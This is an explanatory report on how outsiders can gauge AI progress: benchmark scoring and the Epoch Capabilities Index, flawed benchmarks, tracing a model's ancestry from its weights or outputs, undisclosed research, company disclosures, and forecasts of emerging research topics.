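Compute shows the size of the effort, but someone has to test the resulting model to find out how good it is. Free programs such as EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect give different models the same questions in the same format and score the answers by a fixed rule. For multiple-choice questions, the program can read the model's written answer or compare the probabilities the model gives to each option, which requires the weights or an API that returns probabilities. For programming tasks, the program runs the code the model writes and checks whether it passes tests.

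Testing a model usually produces a percentage score, which public leaderboards can rank against other models' scores. Small differences in score mean little. If a model solves 80% of 731 tasks, the margin of error from the choice of tasks alone is about three percentage points either way. Leaderboards that accept developers' own results can also mislead, because a company can publish only the scores it likes. Epoch AI tries to counter this by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones.

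A benchmark also stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, which Epoch AI says usually happens within one to three years. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to its *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing. Two students who sat different exams can be compared if enough other students sat both, because those students' marks show which exam was harder.

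Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
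|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty level more sharply than WeirdML does, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

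### The Bayesian revision

On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, mainly to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry and Álvarez, 2026). The new method starts with a very wide range of possible capabilities and difficulties and finds which combinations fit the scores well. It reports the average for each model and a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the assumptions are right. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, so one erratic benchmark affects the results less.

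To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI fixed the values of the two reference models, so those values have no uncertainty. The published range for any other model describes its position relative to those two.

The new calculation cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. Under the formula, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% corresponds to 44 points. The choice between those cutoffs is a matter of convenience unrelated to the model, though the model's other scores limit its effect.

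A deeper objection concerns the scale itself. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes Epoch AI's claim that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, because the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. This matters little for deciding which of two models is better, but more for claims that progress is speeding up, since a different formula could change how the trend line curves.

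A single number also hides differences between skills. The original paper on the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), used one scale for simplicity and found that the results agreed with expert assessments. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) instead separated fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability to act as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. It found that models had passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence.

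A high ECI score doesn't guarantee good work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Some developers now publish similar indexes that outsiders cannot recompute. Anthropic's version adds the company's internal benchmarks and appears only as a chart, so AB Statistical Consulting had to read the values off the chart for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

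### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but it scored 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC Prize, which organises the test, verified the perfect score.

A setup is everything around the model, such as its instructions, the tools it can use, and how it keeps track of earlier steps. A poor setup can hide a model's abilities, and a tailored one can give it help that its rivals did not get. Two November posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz give scores for OpenAI's Astra of 100% with a tailored setup and 70.3% with the standard one, and a score for Claude Fable 5.2 of 79% with the standard setup. The 100% is more useful for judging whether an OpenAI system can solve these problems at all, while the 70.3% is more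 useful for comparing companies. A reader who compared Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would wrongly conclude that Astra leads under equal conditions.

### When the test is wrong

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the best-known test of AI programming. Its 500 tasks came from real bugs in public software projects, and a model solved a task if its fix passed a set of automated tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in August 2024 and withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

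One reason was contamination. The bugs and their human fixes were on the public web, so models could learn them in training and later reproduce a fix from memory. The other was that some of the tests rejected correct solutions. According to the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, as the audit did not cover the tasks that o3 had solved consistently.

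Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so an analyst cannot assume that the published figures are too high. The combination is especially misleading near the top of the scale, because a model that passes a faulty test may have written a better repair or may have memorised the one the test expects.

OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models went from solving 23.3% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI soon had to examine this benchmark too. Mathematics tests have had similar trouble. A revision of Epoch AI's FrontierMath fixed errors in 42% of its problems (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). By October 2026, Epoch AI had a benchmark auditing initiative, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch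 Brief*.

Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of a flaw in any one of them, but not of a bias that affects them all. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, ECI makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Such tuning might also help explain why CAISI, which used a wider set of tests, placed DeepSeek's V4 further behind the frontier than DeepSeek did.

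### Comparing weights

Besides testing what a model can do, outsiders sometimes want to know where it came from. Hugging Face's model family trees depend on uploaders declaring which model they started from, and an uploader who has broken that model's licence has good reason not to disclose it.

Training normally begins with random parameters, so two models trained separately end up with very different ones, even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still closely resembles its parent. A program can measure the resemblance by treating matching tables of parameters as two long lists and calculating their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. For two random lists of ten million numbers, the similarity is typically within about 0.0003 of zero, so even a value of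 0.1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Someone who copied a model can defeat the simplest version of this test by reordering the parameters without changing the model's answers. More careful methods therefore look for patterns that remain after reordering and further training.

Most similarity scores also don't show which model came from which. If models A and B are similar, A could have come from B, B from A, or both from something else. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses a third model from the same family to help distinguish these cases. Suppose a parent has two children whose fine-tuning changed the parameters in unrelated ways. Measured from the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles. Measured from either child, the directions to the parent and the sibling are closer together, because both involve undoing that child's own changes. If the two sets of changes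 are equally large, this angle is 45 degrees. Real fine-tuning is messier, but the difference in angles can still indicate which model came first.

### Comparing outputs

If the suspect model is available only through an API, the tester has to compare its answers with those of other models. *TokenPrint* (2026) asks each model the same 250 knowledge questions and compares the top-ranked predicted tokens. The score is the number of tokens two models share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both, so two lists of ten with six in common would score 6/14, or 43%. In a pool of 32 models with documented relationships, closer relatives had more similar results. *TokenPrint* warns that outputs can't reliably establish an exact line of descent. Models trained on similar text may give similar answers for that reason alone.

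*Stemma* (2026) requires less access to the suspect model. The tester needs detailed predictions from the supposed parent, but only ordinary written answers from the suspect. The method assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to recognise the test questions or change its answers to them. This assumption is reasonable if the uploader was careless, but poor if a company expects an investigation.

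*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes the provenance test whose error rates are easiest to interpret. A model tends to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning. If the developer shuffled the training data at random, an unrelated model should predict the later texts no better than the earlier ones. The tester measures how well the suspect model predicts each text and checks whether this correlates with the order of the texts in the original model's training.

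The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model showing such a strong correlation was around one in 100 million or less. At that strict standard, the test missed at most 15% of the real descendants. The researchers also tried to identify a model from text it had written, without asking it any questions. They could do this with a few hundred tokens by retraining copies of the original on reshuffled data. A method that needed less computation, which looked for phrases in common with the training data, required several hundred thousand tokens.

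These results are excellent, but the tester needs the parent model's training data in its original order. The developers of Pythia and OLMo published this data. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published it for their main models, so an outsider couldn't use this test to show that a product came from Qwen, although Alibaba might be able to.

Other methods often rely on a similarity threshold that seemed to work in earlier experiments, or choose the most similar candidate. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises both for lacking statistical guarantees. Choosing the most similar candidate is especially risky because it always returns a parent, even for a model trained from scratch.

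### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its open-weight model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely the attention parameters varied in each layer of the two models. The patterns across layers had a correlation of 0.927, which the group took as evidence that Huawei had adapted Qwen instead of training from scratch.

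Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this. It said that Pangu was not made by further training another company's model, that its design contained important innovations of its own, and that the team had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The correlation alone could not establish whether Pangu was derived from Qwen. It reduced billions of parameters to a few dozen numbers per model, and similar designs and training methods could make those numbers rise and fall in similar places. Interpreting the 0.927 score requires knowing how often unrelated models of the same type score that high, and a handful of comparisons can't establish that false accusations would be rare. A close match between the parameters themselves would have been much stronger evidence, but HonestAGI theorized that Huawei had converted Qwen into a different design, which would make direct comparison difficult.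 Huawei could have helped its case by releasing Pangu's training logs or intermediate versions from early in its training.

Two models can be related in more than one way, even when their history is undisputed. R1 started from V3's weights, while the finished V3 learned some of its reasoning from the answers of an earlier model in the R1 series, a process called distillation. Comparing weights can detect the first link but not the second, because distillation passes on behaviour without copying parameters. Comparing outputs might detect both links but would not easily distinguish them.

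### With the weights or only an API

| To find out | With the weights | With only an API |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Count them | Guess from speed, price and scores |
| Training compute | Calculate it, if the developer gives the number of tokens | Estimate it from scores or reported hardware |
| Capability | Run any test, and repeat it years later | Run most tests while the provider offers the model |
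| Ancestry | Compare parameters and outputs | Compare outputs |

API tests are also less stable. A provider can change the model behind a name, add hidden instructions, or block certain questions, and the tester may not notice. If a score drops between March and June, the cause might be a new model, a new filter, or chance. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep the model fixed and vary the setup, which would be the obvious way to investigate a gap like Astra's.

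Neither kind of access provides a reliable list of the training data, although a model may repeat passages it has memorised. Outsiders also cannot tell from a finished model how many experiments came before it, because a team that found the right design at the first attempt could have released exactly the same weights as one that had tried a hundred others. DeepSeek says its $5.576 million cost figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and tests of designs and data.

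## How much AI research leaves no public trace?

Outsiders never see a large body of AI research, including the designs that DeepSeek tested and dropped while developing V3. Nobody can say what share of all AI research this is, because nobody can count the unseen part. But research stays unseen for several unrelated reasons, and for some of them there is enough evidence to estimate roughly how much is missing.

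### Why research stays out of sight

Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of this went on the final training runs of models it released. The tools described so far would miss nearly all of the rest, even though many experiments shape later models. Successes are also more likely than failures to be made public. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, warns of this bias in reports of AI systems contributing to AI research. An outsider can't calculate how often such systems succeed without knowing how many attempts failed.

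Companies also hide successful work so that rivals can't copy it. In 2020, Stanford HAI found about as many notable models with open-source training code as with unreleased code. In 2025, it found four with open-source code and 80 with unreleased code. Frontier labs, which train the most capable models, have also stopped disclosing how many parameters their models have. Reported counts have therefore stayed near one trillion for three years, though Stanford HAI thinks the real numbers have probably risen.

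The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models' training data, computing power, capabilities, risks and usage policies. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. The later edition added questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall. The index measures disclosure about finished products, so a company could score well without publishing any of its research.

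Some research that seems to be missing from the public record has only been delayed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Suppose a laboratory writes 100 such papers a year and starts to delay each by six months. It will publish about 50 in the first year and 100 in every year after that. An analyst who looks only at the first year will see output halve, even though the laboratory is writing as many papers as before. For the first six months, the analyst could not distinguish the delay from a permanent ban by counting papers.

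The closest measure to a publication rate for leading companies is Stanford HAI's count of industry papers among each year's 100 most cited. The count is falling, but it can't show whether companies are publishing less or publishing as much while withholding their best ideas.

Other models never leave the company that trained them. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. They learned of three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not yet released, and a fourth from 2022, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 2022 model was missing from every public list for about four years.

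Without that kind of access, outsiders may not even be able to tell whether an internal model mattered. In 2024 Anthropic announced a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but never released it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* gives two explanations. Bloomberg had reported that the model's timetable was slipping amid disappointing results from large training runs across the industry. SemiAnalysis wrote that Opus had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the following January that no larger model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. All three accounts relied on inside knowledge or sources, and the public record could not show which was right.

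Military and classified research is even harder to measure. The US patent office counts the applications that the government keeps secret, about 6,000 in recent years, but the total covers all technologies, with no separate figure for AI.

Research can also be public in one country and closed to readers elsewhere. In 2023 CNKI, the large Chinese database that ETO can no longer use, cut off many foreign universities from parts of its collection, including dissertations and conference papers. The loss could be considerable, because many of the AI papers in CSET's 2023 comparison had a title or abstract in Chinese, although many of those would also be in other databases. Readers in Beijing can still find the restricted papers, so they are missing only from foreign counts.

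Finally, some knowledge is never written down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Large training runs probably involve a lot of similar know-how, such as when to restart an unstable run. When people with this know-how change employers, the only public trace may be their new affiliation.

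### OpenAI publishes its loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI released a measurement that, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, frontier labs usually guard as a trade secret. It was the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

Loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

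In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better. A 2026 model that began solving open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The models' capabilities improved more than these small increases suggest.

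OpenAI's chart of the losses shows what Pachocki calls "a steep acceleration in 2026". He attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI doing the research.

The test text is OpenAI's own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also passes on worries that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An uncorrected change would affect comparisons across 2024 but can't easily explain a sharp fall that began two years later. Microsoft, which had OpenAI's permission to use the same text and splits it into tokens the same way, then reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the only direct comparison between two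 companies that the disclosure has produced so far.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Outsiders were roughly right about what happened earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described the argument that growth in pretraining had paused because companies had run short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. OpenAI's record fits this, with little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But outsiders had no way to tell when the pause had ended.

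Benchmarks were a poor guide because other kinds of progress also affect them. On December 4, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki by publishing Claude's loss curve and comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
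|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. The gain came from later training, which taught the models to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the others but still scored below o1. An analyst inferring pretraining progress from these scores would have wrongly concluded that it surged between GPT-4o and o3, and would have missed the real improvement in GPT-4.5.

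Epoch AI had already found that progress sped up on three of four public measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a test that gives models few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. These results were good evidence about capabilities, but the acceleration they showed began while OpenAI's pretraining was not advancing.

Estimates of training compute would not have shown the full change either, because better methods can lower the loss without extra compute. Outsiders also could not measure OpenAI's loss through its API. They can calculate the loss of an open-weight base model on any text, but OpenAI sells access to models that have been through further training, which changes their predictions.

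The closest thing to a public trace was a press report. In December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a new model, code-named Garlic, to counter Google's recent gains, and outside observers later linked the model to a new pretraining method. Anyone who paid for the article got a useful hint about timing, but nobody could have worked out from it how steep the acceleration would be.

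### What a prospectus has to reveal

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, called Form S-1. It is liable for false or misleading statements in the prospectus, which therefore carries more weight than a blog post. But the company doesn't have to describe its research promptly or in any detail. Anthropic (2026) submitted its first draft confidentially on June 1 and made its filing public in late October. This was within the rules, which require publication at least 15 days before the company begins presenting itself to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

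The prospectus runs to nearly 440 pages, 93 of them on risks, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Its most quoted figures on research concern code. Anthropic stated that its model Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic never defines a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and doesn't say how much of the code goes into use without human corrections. The filing also includes Anthropic's warning that several of its operating figures haven't been verified by a third party.

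An earlier figure makes the 45 harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the company's code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the old level, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that the figure still implied that individual researchers were working more than twice as fast. One quarter later the multiple was over five times as high. The baselines differ, but that should make the earlier multiple larger, because Kwa describes the eightfold rise as a comparison with the time before AI, and engineers in 2024 already had some help from AI.

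Either Anthropic's code output rose more than fivefold in about three months, or the company counted differently. A jump is possible, since the value of Claude's use inside the company rose more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But outsiders can't tell how much of the increase was useful research, for the same reason that GitHub commits have become hard to interpret.

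Companies also use different units. OpenAI reports running time, and said that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Running time can't be converted into lines of code, so the two companies' figures can't show which has automated more.

A slide attributed to Anthropic's presentation to investors appears to reveal much more than it does. It charts the "compute multiplier" in pretraining; a multiplier of four means training the same model with a quarter of the computing power. The line rises ever more steeply from July 2024 to October 2026, but the vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the positions of the points as approximate and purely illustrative. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote made the chart meaningless,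 while a former Anthropic employee called it standard legal wording. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, wished he could discuss the absolute figures but was bound by a confidentiality agreement. The chart is reasonable evidence that Anthropic wanted investors to expect faster progress, but it does little to establish the actual rate.

### System cards and outside inspectors

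Developers often release a model together with a system card, a document describing its abilities, tests and risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish some of this information in a report when they release a new frontier model, though they may remove trade secrets. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, some of them much less. If his figure covers every stage of training, Anthropic published most of that year's Claude system cards because of its own policy, which it can change.

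METR has compared several of Anthropic's documents with evidence that the public could not see. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the automated research section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. METR also noted that the section relied heavily on unpublished material. METR later read both the public and private versions of a report published in August and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

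Unreleased models explain part of the difference between what outsiders and inspectors see. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only public models, one could argue that a single model, Mythos, was an unusually large step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated its rate of progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR added newer internal models and estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card's estimate was well within that range, so the problem was more with its timing than its size.

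METR's readers have to take a lot on trust, however. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the November report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Redaction was lighter when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But that report assessed the danger of the models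 misbehaving, which reveals less to competitors than an explanation of why research is speeding up.

### Reading silence

An absence of publications can be a clue that research has become secret. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. Early in 1942 Flerov looked through foreign journals for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and also noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. That April he wrote to Stalin that the work must have become secret. American physicists had in fact been withholding such papers since 1940, and the United States was working on a bomb.

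Flerov's inference was strong because he knew who should have been publishing and they had been publishing a lot. Scientists published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, the year after its discovery. His case was weaker at ruling out other explanations, since the war had moved many physicists to other work, such as radar. But many universities had stopped publishing on fission at the same time, soon after it became one of the most exciting subjects in physics.

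A gap in one person's publications is stronger evidence if they used to publish often. If papers appear at random times, someone who averages four a year has about a 2% chance of publishing none in a given year, while someone who averages one has a 37% chance. Ten people who average one each have almost no chance of all publishing nothing in the same year by chance alone, provided that their reasons for publishing are independent.

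AI researchers who join the same company fail that last condition, because one policy can stop them all from publishing, whatever they are working on. Suppose that 10% of recruits join a project close to a major advance, and that 90% of them and 75% of the other recruits stop publishing. A recruit who stops publishing then has about a 12% chance of being on the important project, only slightly more than the 10% chance for any recruit. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real at any company where it is normal for staff not to publish.

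Databases can also make researchers seem less active than they are. OpenAlex may create a second profile for a researcher who changes employer and subject, so the first shows no new papers. ETO warns that its latest two years of papers may be incomplete, and arXiv's 2025 restrictions on reviews and position papers would reduce the number of papers some authors post there, even if their work had not changed.

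A pattern closer to Flerov's would be more informative. If researchers at several companies stopped publishing on one narrow subject at about the same time but kept publishing on others, neither a general ban on publishing nor a change of employer would explain it. The analyst would still have to confirm that the subject had not gone out of fashion, for example by checking whether universities were still working on it and whether new products seemed to use it.

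Even a well-informed guess about why a company is silent can be wrong. When Anthropic did not immediately publish loss figures after OpenAI's disclosure, Mowshowitz suggested that securities law might be the obstacle, because the company had just sold shares and was in a "quiet period" until December 14. But Kaplan published Claude's loss curve on December 4.

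## Can open data give early warning of an advance?

Flerov found a secret by reading the journals himself. In September 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds risky research for the US intelligence agencies, announced Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), a programme to scan journals with software and identify new technologies before they matured. FUSE ran until 2017.

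The program's central hypothesis, in IARPA's words, was that technical emergence "leaves discernible traces in the public scientific and patent literature". IARPA wanted forecasts two to five years ahead, in many disciplines and in both English and Chinese, with enough evidence for an analyst to check them. IARPA hired teams led by BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN and SRI International, according to *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery of Emerging Technical* (2011), a release from its parent office, ODNI.

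### What FUSE looked for

FUSE counted a technical term as emerging if it was new, kept appearing for several years, attracted a community of authors, and turned up in a growing number of papers or patents. Researchers still had to decide how new the term had to be, how many years it had to last, and how fast its use had to grow. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015), a review of the field, found that measures of emergence differed greatly even between studies that used the same techniques.

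Novelty is visible in the first paper, but persistence takes years to show. An analyst who waits for all four signs will therefore give later warnings but raise fewer false alarms. Liu and Porter (2020), in *A 3-dimensional analysis for evaluating technology emergence indicators*, found that terms with a similar set of signs mostly stayed in use.

*Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (McKeown, Daume and colleagues, 2016) describes the Columbia team's attempt to predict which terms would become prominent. The team collected the papers that mentioned a term and measured, among other things, who worked with whom and whether authors cited earlier work with approval. From papers published between 1997 and 2003, their program correctly predicted that "microRNA" would spread in 2004–2007 and "rewiring" would not. The full text of 3.8 million articles gave better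 predictions than 48 million records without full text, and combining the two worked best. This is a problem for users of free tools, which mostly provide titles and abstracts. At OpenAlex's price of one cent per file, 3.8 million articles would cost $38,000.

In the FUSE-funded paper *Validating emerging topics in science and technology*, Small, Boyack and Klavans (2013) picked the 25 citation clusters with the strongest signs of emergence in each year from 2007 to 2010. Removing repeats left 71 topics. On average, a topic emerged in their data 2.3 years after its most cited paper or the outside event that set it off. Cloud computing, for example, made the list in 2010, three years after the event they linked it to.

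Nobody had a list of topics that really were emerging, so Small and colleagues checked whether prizewinners had worked in the clusters the method had picked. Five of the 11 winners of the new Breakthrough Prizes in life sciences had. The researchers judged this evidence encouraging but inconclusive, and they did not look for important topics that the method had missed.

Dewey Murdick, FUSE's first manager, later called measuring success the programme's main challenge. The teams tried ranking topics against expert opinion and ranking terms by their later use, and ran into technical problems with both. For instance, a topic that goes from two papers to six has tripled, but that growth may mean nothing. FUSE produced useful methods and some persuasive examples, but it did not establish how often an analyst could trust a warning.

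### Research forecasts and storm warnings

Murdick and two of the researchers from the 2013 study then tried a simpler target. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) grouped 38.7 million papers from the paid database Scopus into 91,726 clusters and tried to predict which would grow exceptionally over the next three years. Exceptional growth meant that a cluster's share of the world's papers rose by at least 8% a year from its previous peak, which corresponds to about 10% more papers each year.

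Four measures went into the forecast: how recently the cluster's share had peaked, how new its papers were, whether they had begun citing newer work, and how many appeared in the top 250 journals. To score the results, the researchers borrowed a formula from weather forecasting:

Score = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

They set the pass mark at 25%, which they took to be the state of the art for predicting a major storm three days ahead. A forecaster at that level catches half of the storms and is right about one warning in three. With 100 storms, that means 50 hits, 50 misses and 100 false alarms. The score is the number of hits divided by the total of all three, or 50/200.

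With all clusters included, the method failed this test every year, but it passed in most years when the researchers left out clusters with fewer than 20 papers a year. The following counts, calculated from their published rates, are for forecasts made with data up to 2014 and checked in 2017.

| | All computing | Computer vision and language | Politics, law, economics and management |
|---|---|---|---|
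| Clusters | 3,261 | 522 | 4,473 |
| Grew exceptionally | 172 | 43 | 155 |
| Warnings | 258 | 65 | 233 |
| Hits | 111 | 33 | 46 |
| False alarms | 147 | 32 | 187 |
| Misses | 61 | 10 | 109 |
| Score | 35% | 44% | 13% |

In computing, 258 random picks would have produced about 14 hits, so 111 hits is a strong result. But the test was slightly easier than real forecasting, because the researchers always set the number of warnings at one and a half times the number of clusters that turned out to grow fast. In a real forecast, nobody knows in advance how many clusters will grow fast.

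Much of the method's success also comes from momentum, since most of its hits are topics that were already on the way up. In 2013, about 5,400 of the 27,300 larger clusters had their highest share of world publications to date. About 18% of these went on to grow exceptionally, and they made up 82% of all the clusters that did. Issuing a warning for all 5,400 would have scored 17%. The full method does better, mainly because it raises fewer false alarms.

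Klavans and colleagues chose to forecast three years ahead because publication delays make forecasts of less than two years impractical and they expected the structure of research to change too much over more than five years. *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) provides 81 possible indicators for 20,747 clusters. Later work on the same number of clusters raised accuracy from 32.2% to 39.6%, partly by making separate predictions for each of 26 fields.

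### Growth forecasts in the Map of Science

CSET, where Murdick had moved, adapted the method for its own data. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) merged four databases, including a Chinese one, and tested forecasts for three past periods. The average score was 17%, the same as the peak rule would have scored on the cleaner Scopus data. For AI clusters the score was 19%, but it ranged from 8% to 43% depending on how the software, which has a random element, grouped the papers. The team still forecast extreme growth between May 2020 and May 2023 for 161 of 600 AI clusters.

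This model supplied the first growth forecasts in the Map of Science. Users can filter the map to show only the clusters it flags for extreme growth. ETO makes predictions only for clusters with at least 20 articles from the past 12 months. Each prediction is a yes or no, so users can't tell a near certainty from a close call.

In practice the model did badly. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10% of the clusters the model selected went on to have extreme growth. Fewer than 9% of clusters in ETO's training data grew that fast, so random picks might have done almost as well. ETO has since replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, such as its age, past publication counts and number of collaborating countries. The map's documentation still describes the old model. The new model's AI selections include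 clusters on vision-language models for controlling robots and AI agents for space exploration.

ETO trained the network on forecasts for 2015 to 2022, tested it on the 20% of clusters held back from training, and found "huge gains" over the old model. This is the most recent test of machine forecasts for AI topics, but it was an easy one. The test clusters come from the same years as the training clusters, so the network could learn from the training clusters how the pandemic or a boom in AI affected the test clusters. CSET last redefined its clusters in 2025, so ETO probably also trained the network on groupings that reflect citations from after the forecast dates. Klavans and colleagues had warned that this kind of leak could distort results. The forecasts made with data up to the end of 2025 will be a fairer test, but they cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can score them before 2029.

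### A growing topic is not a new capability

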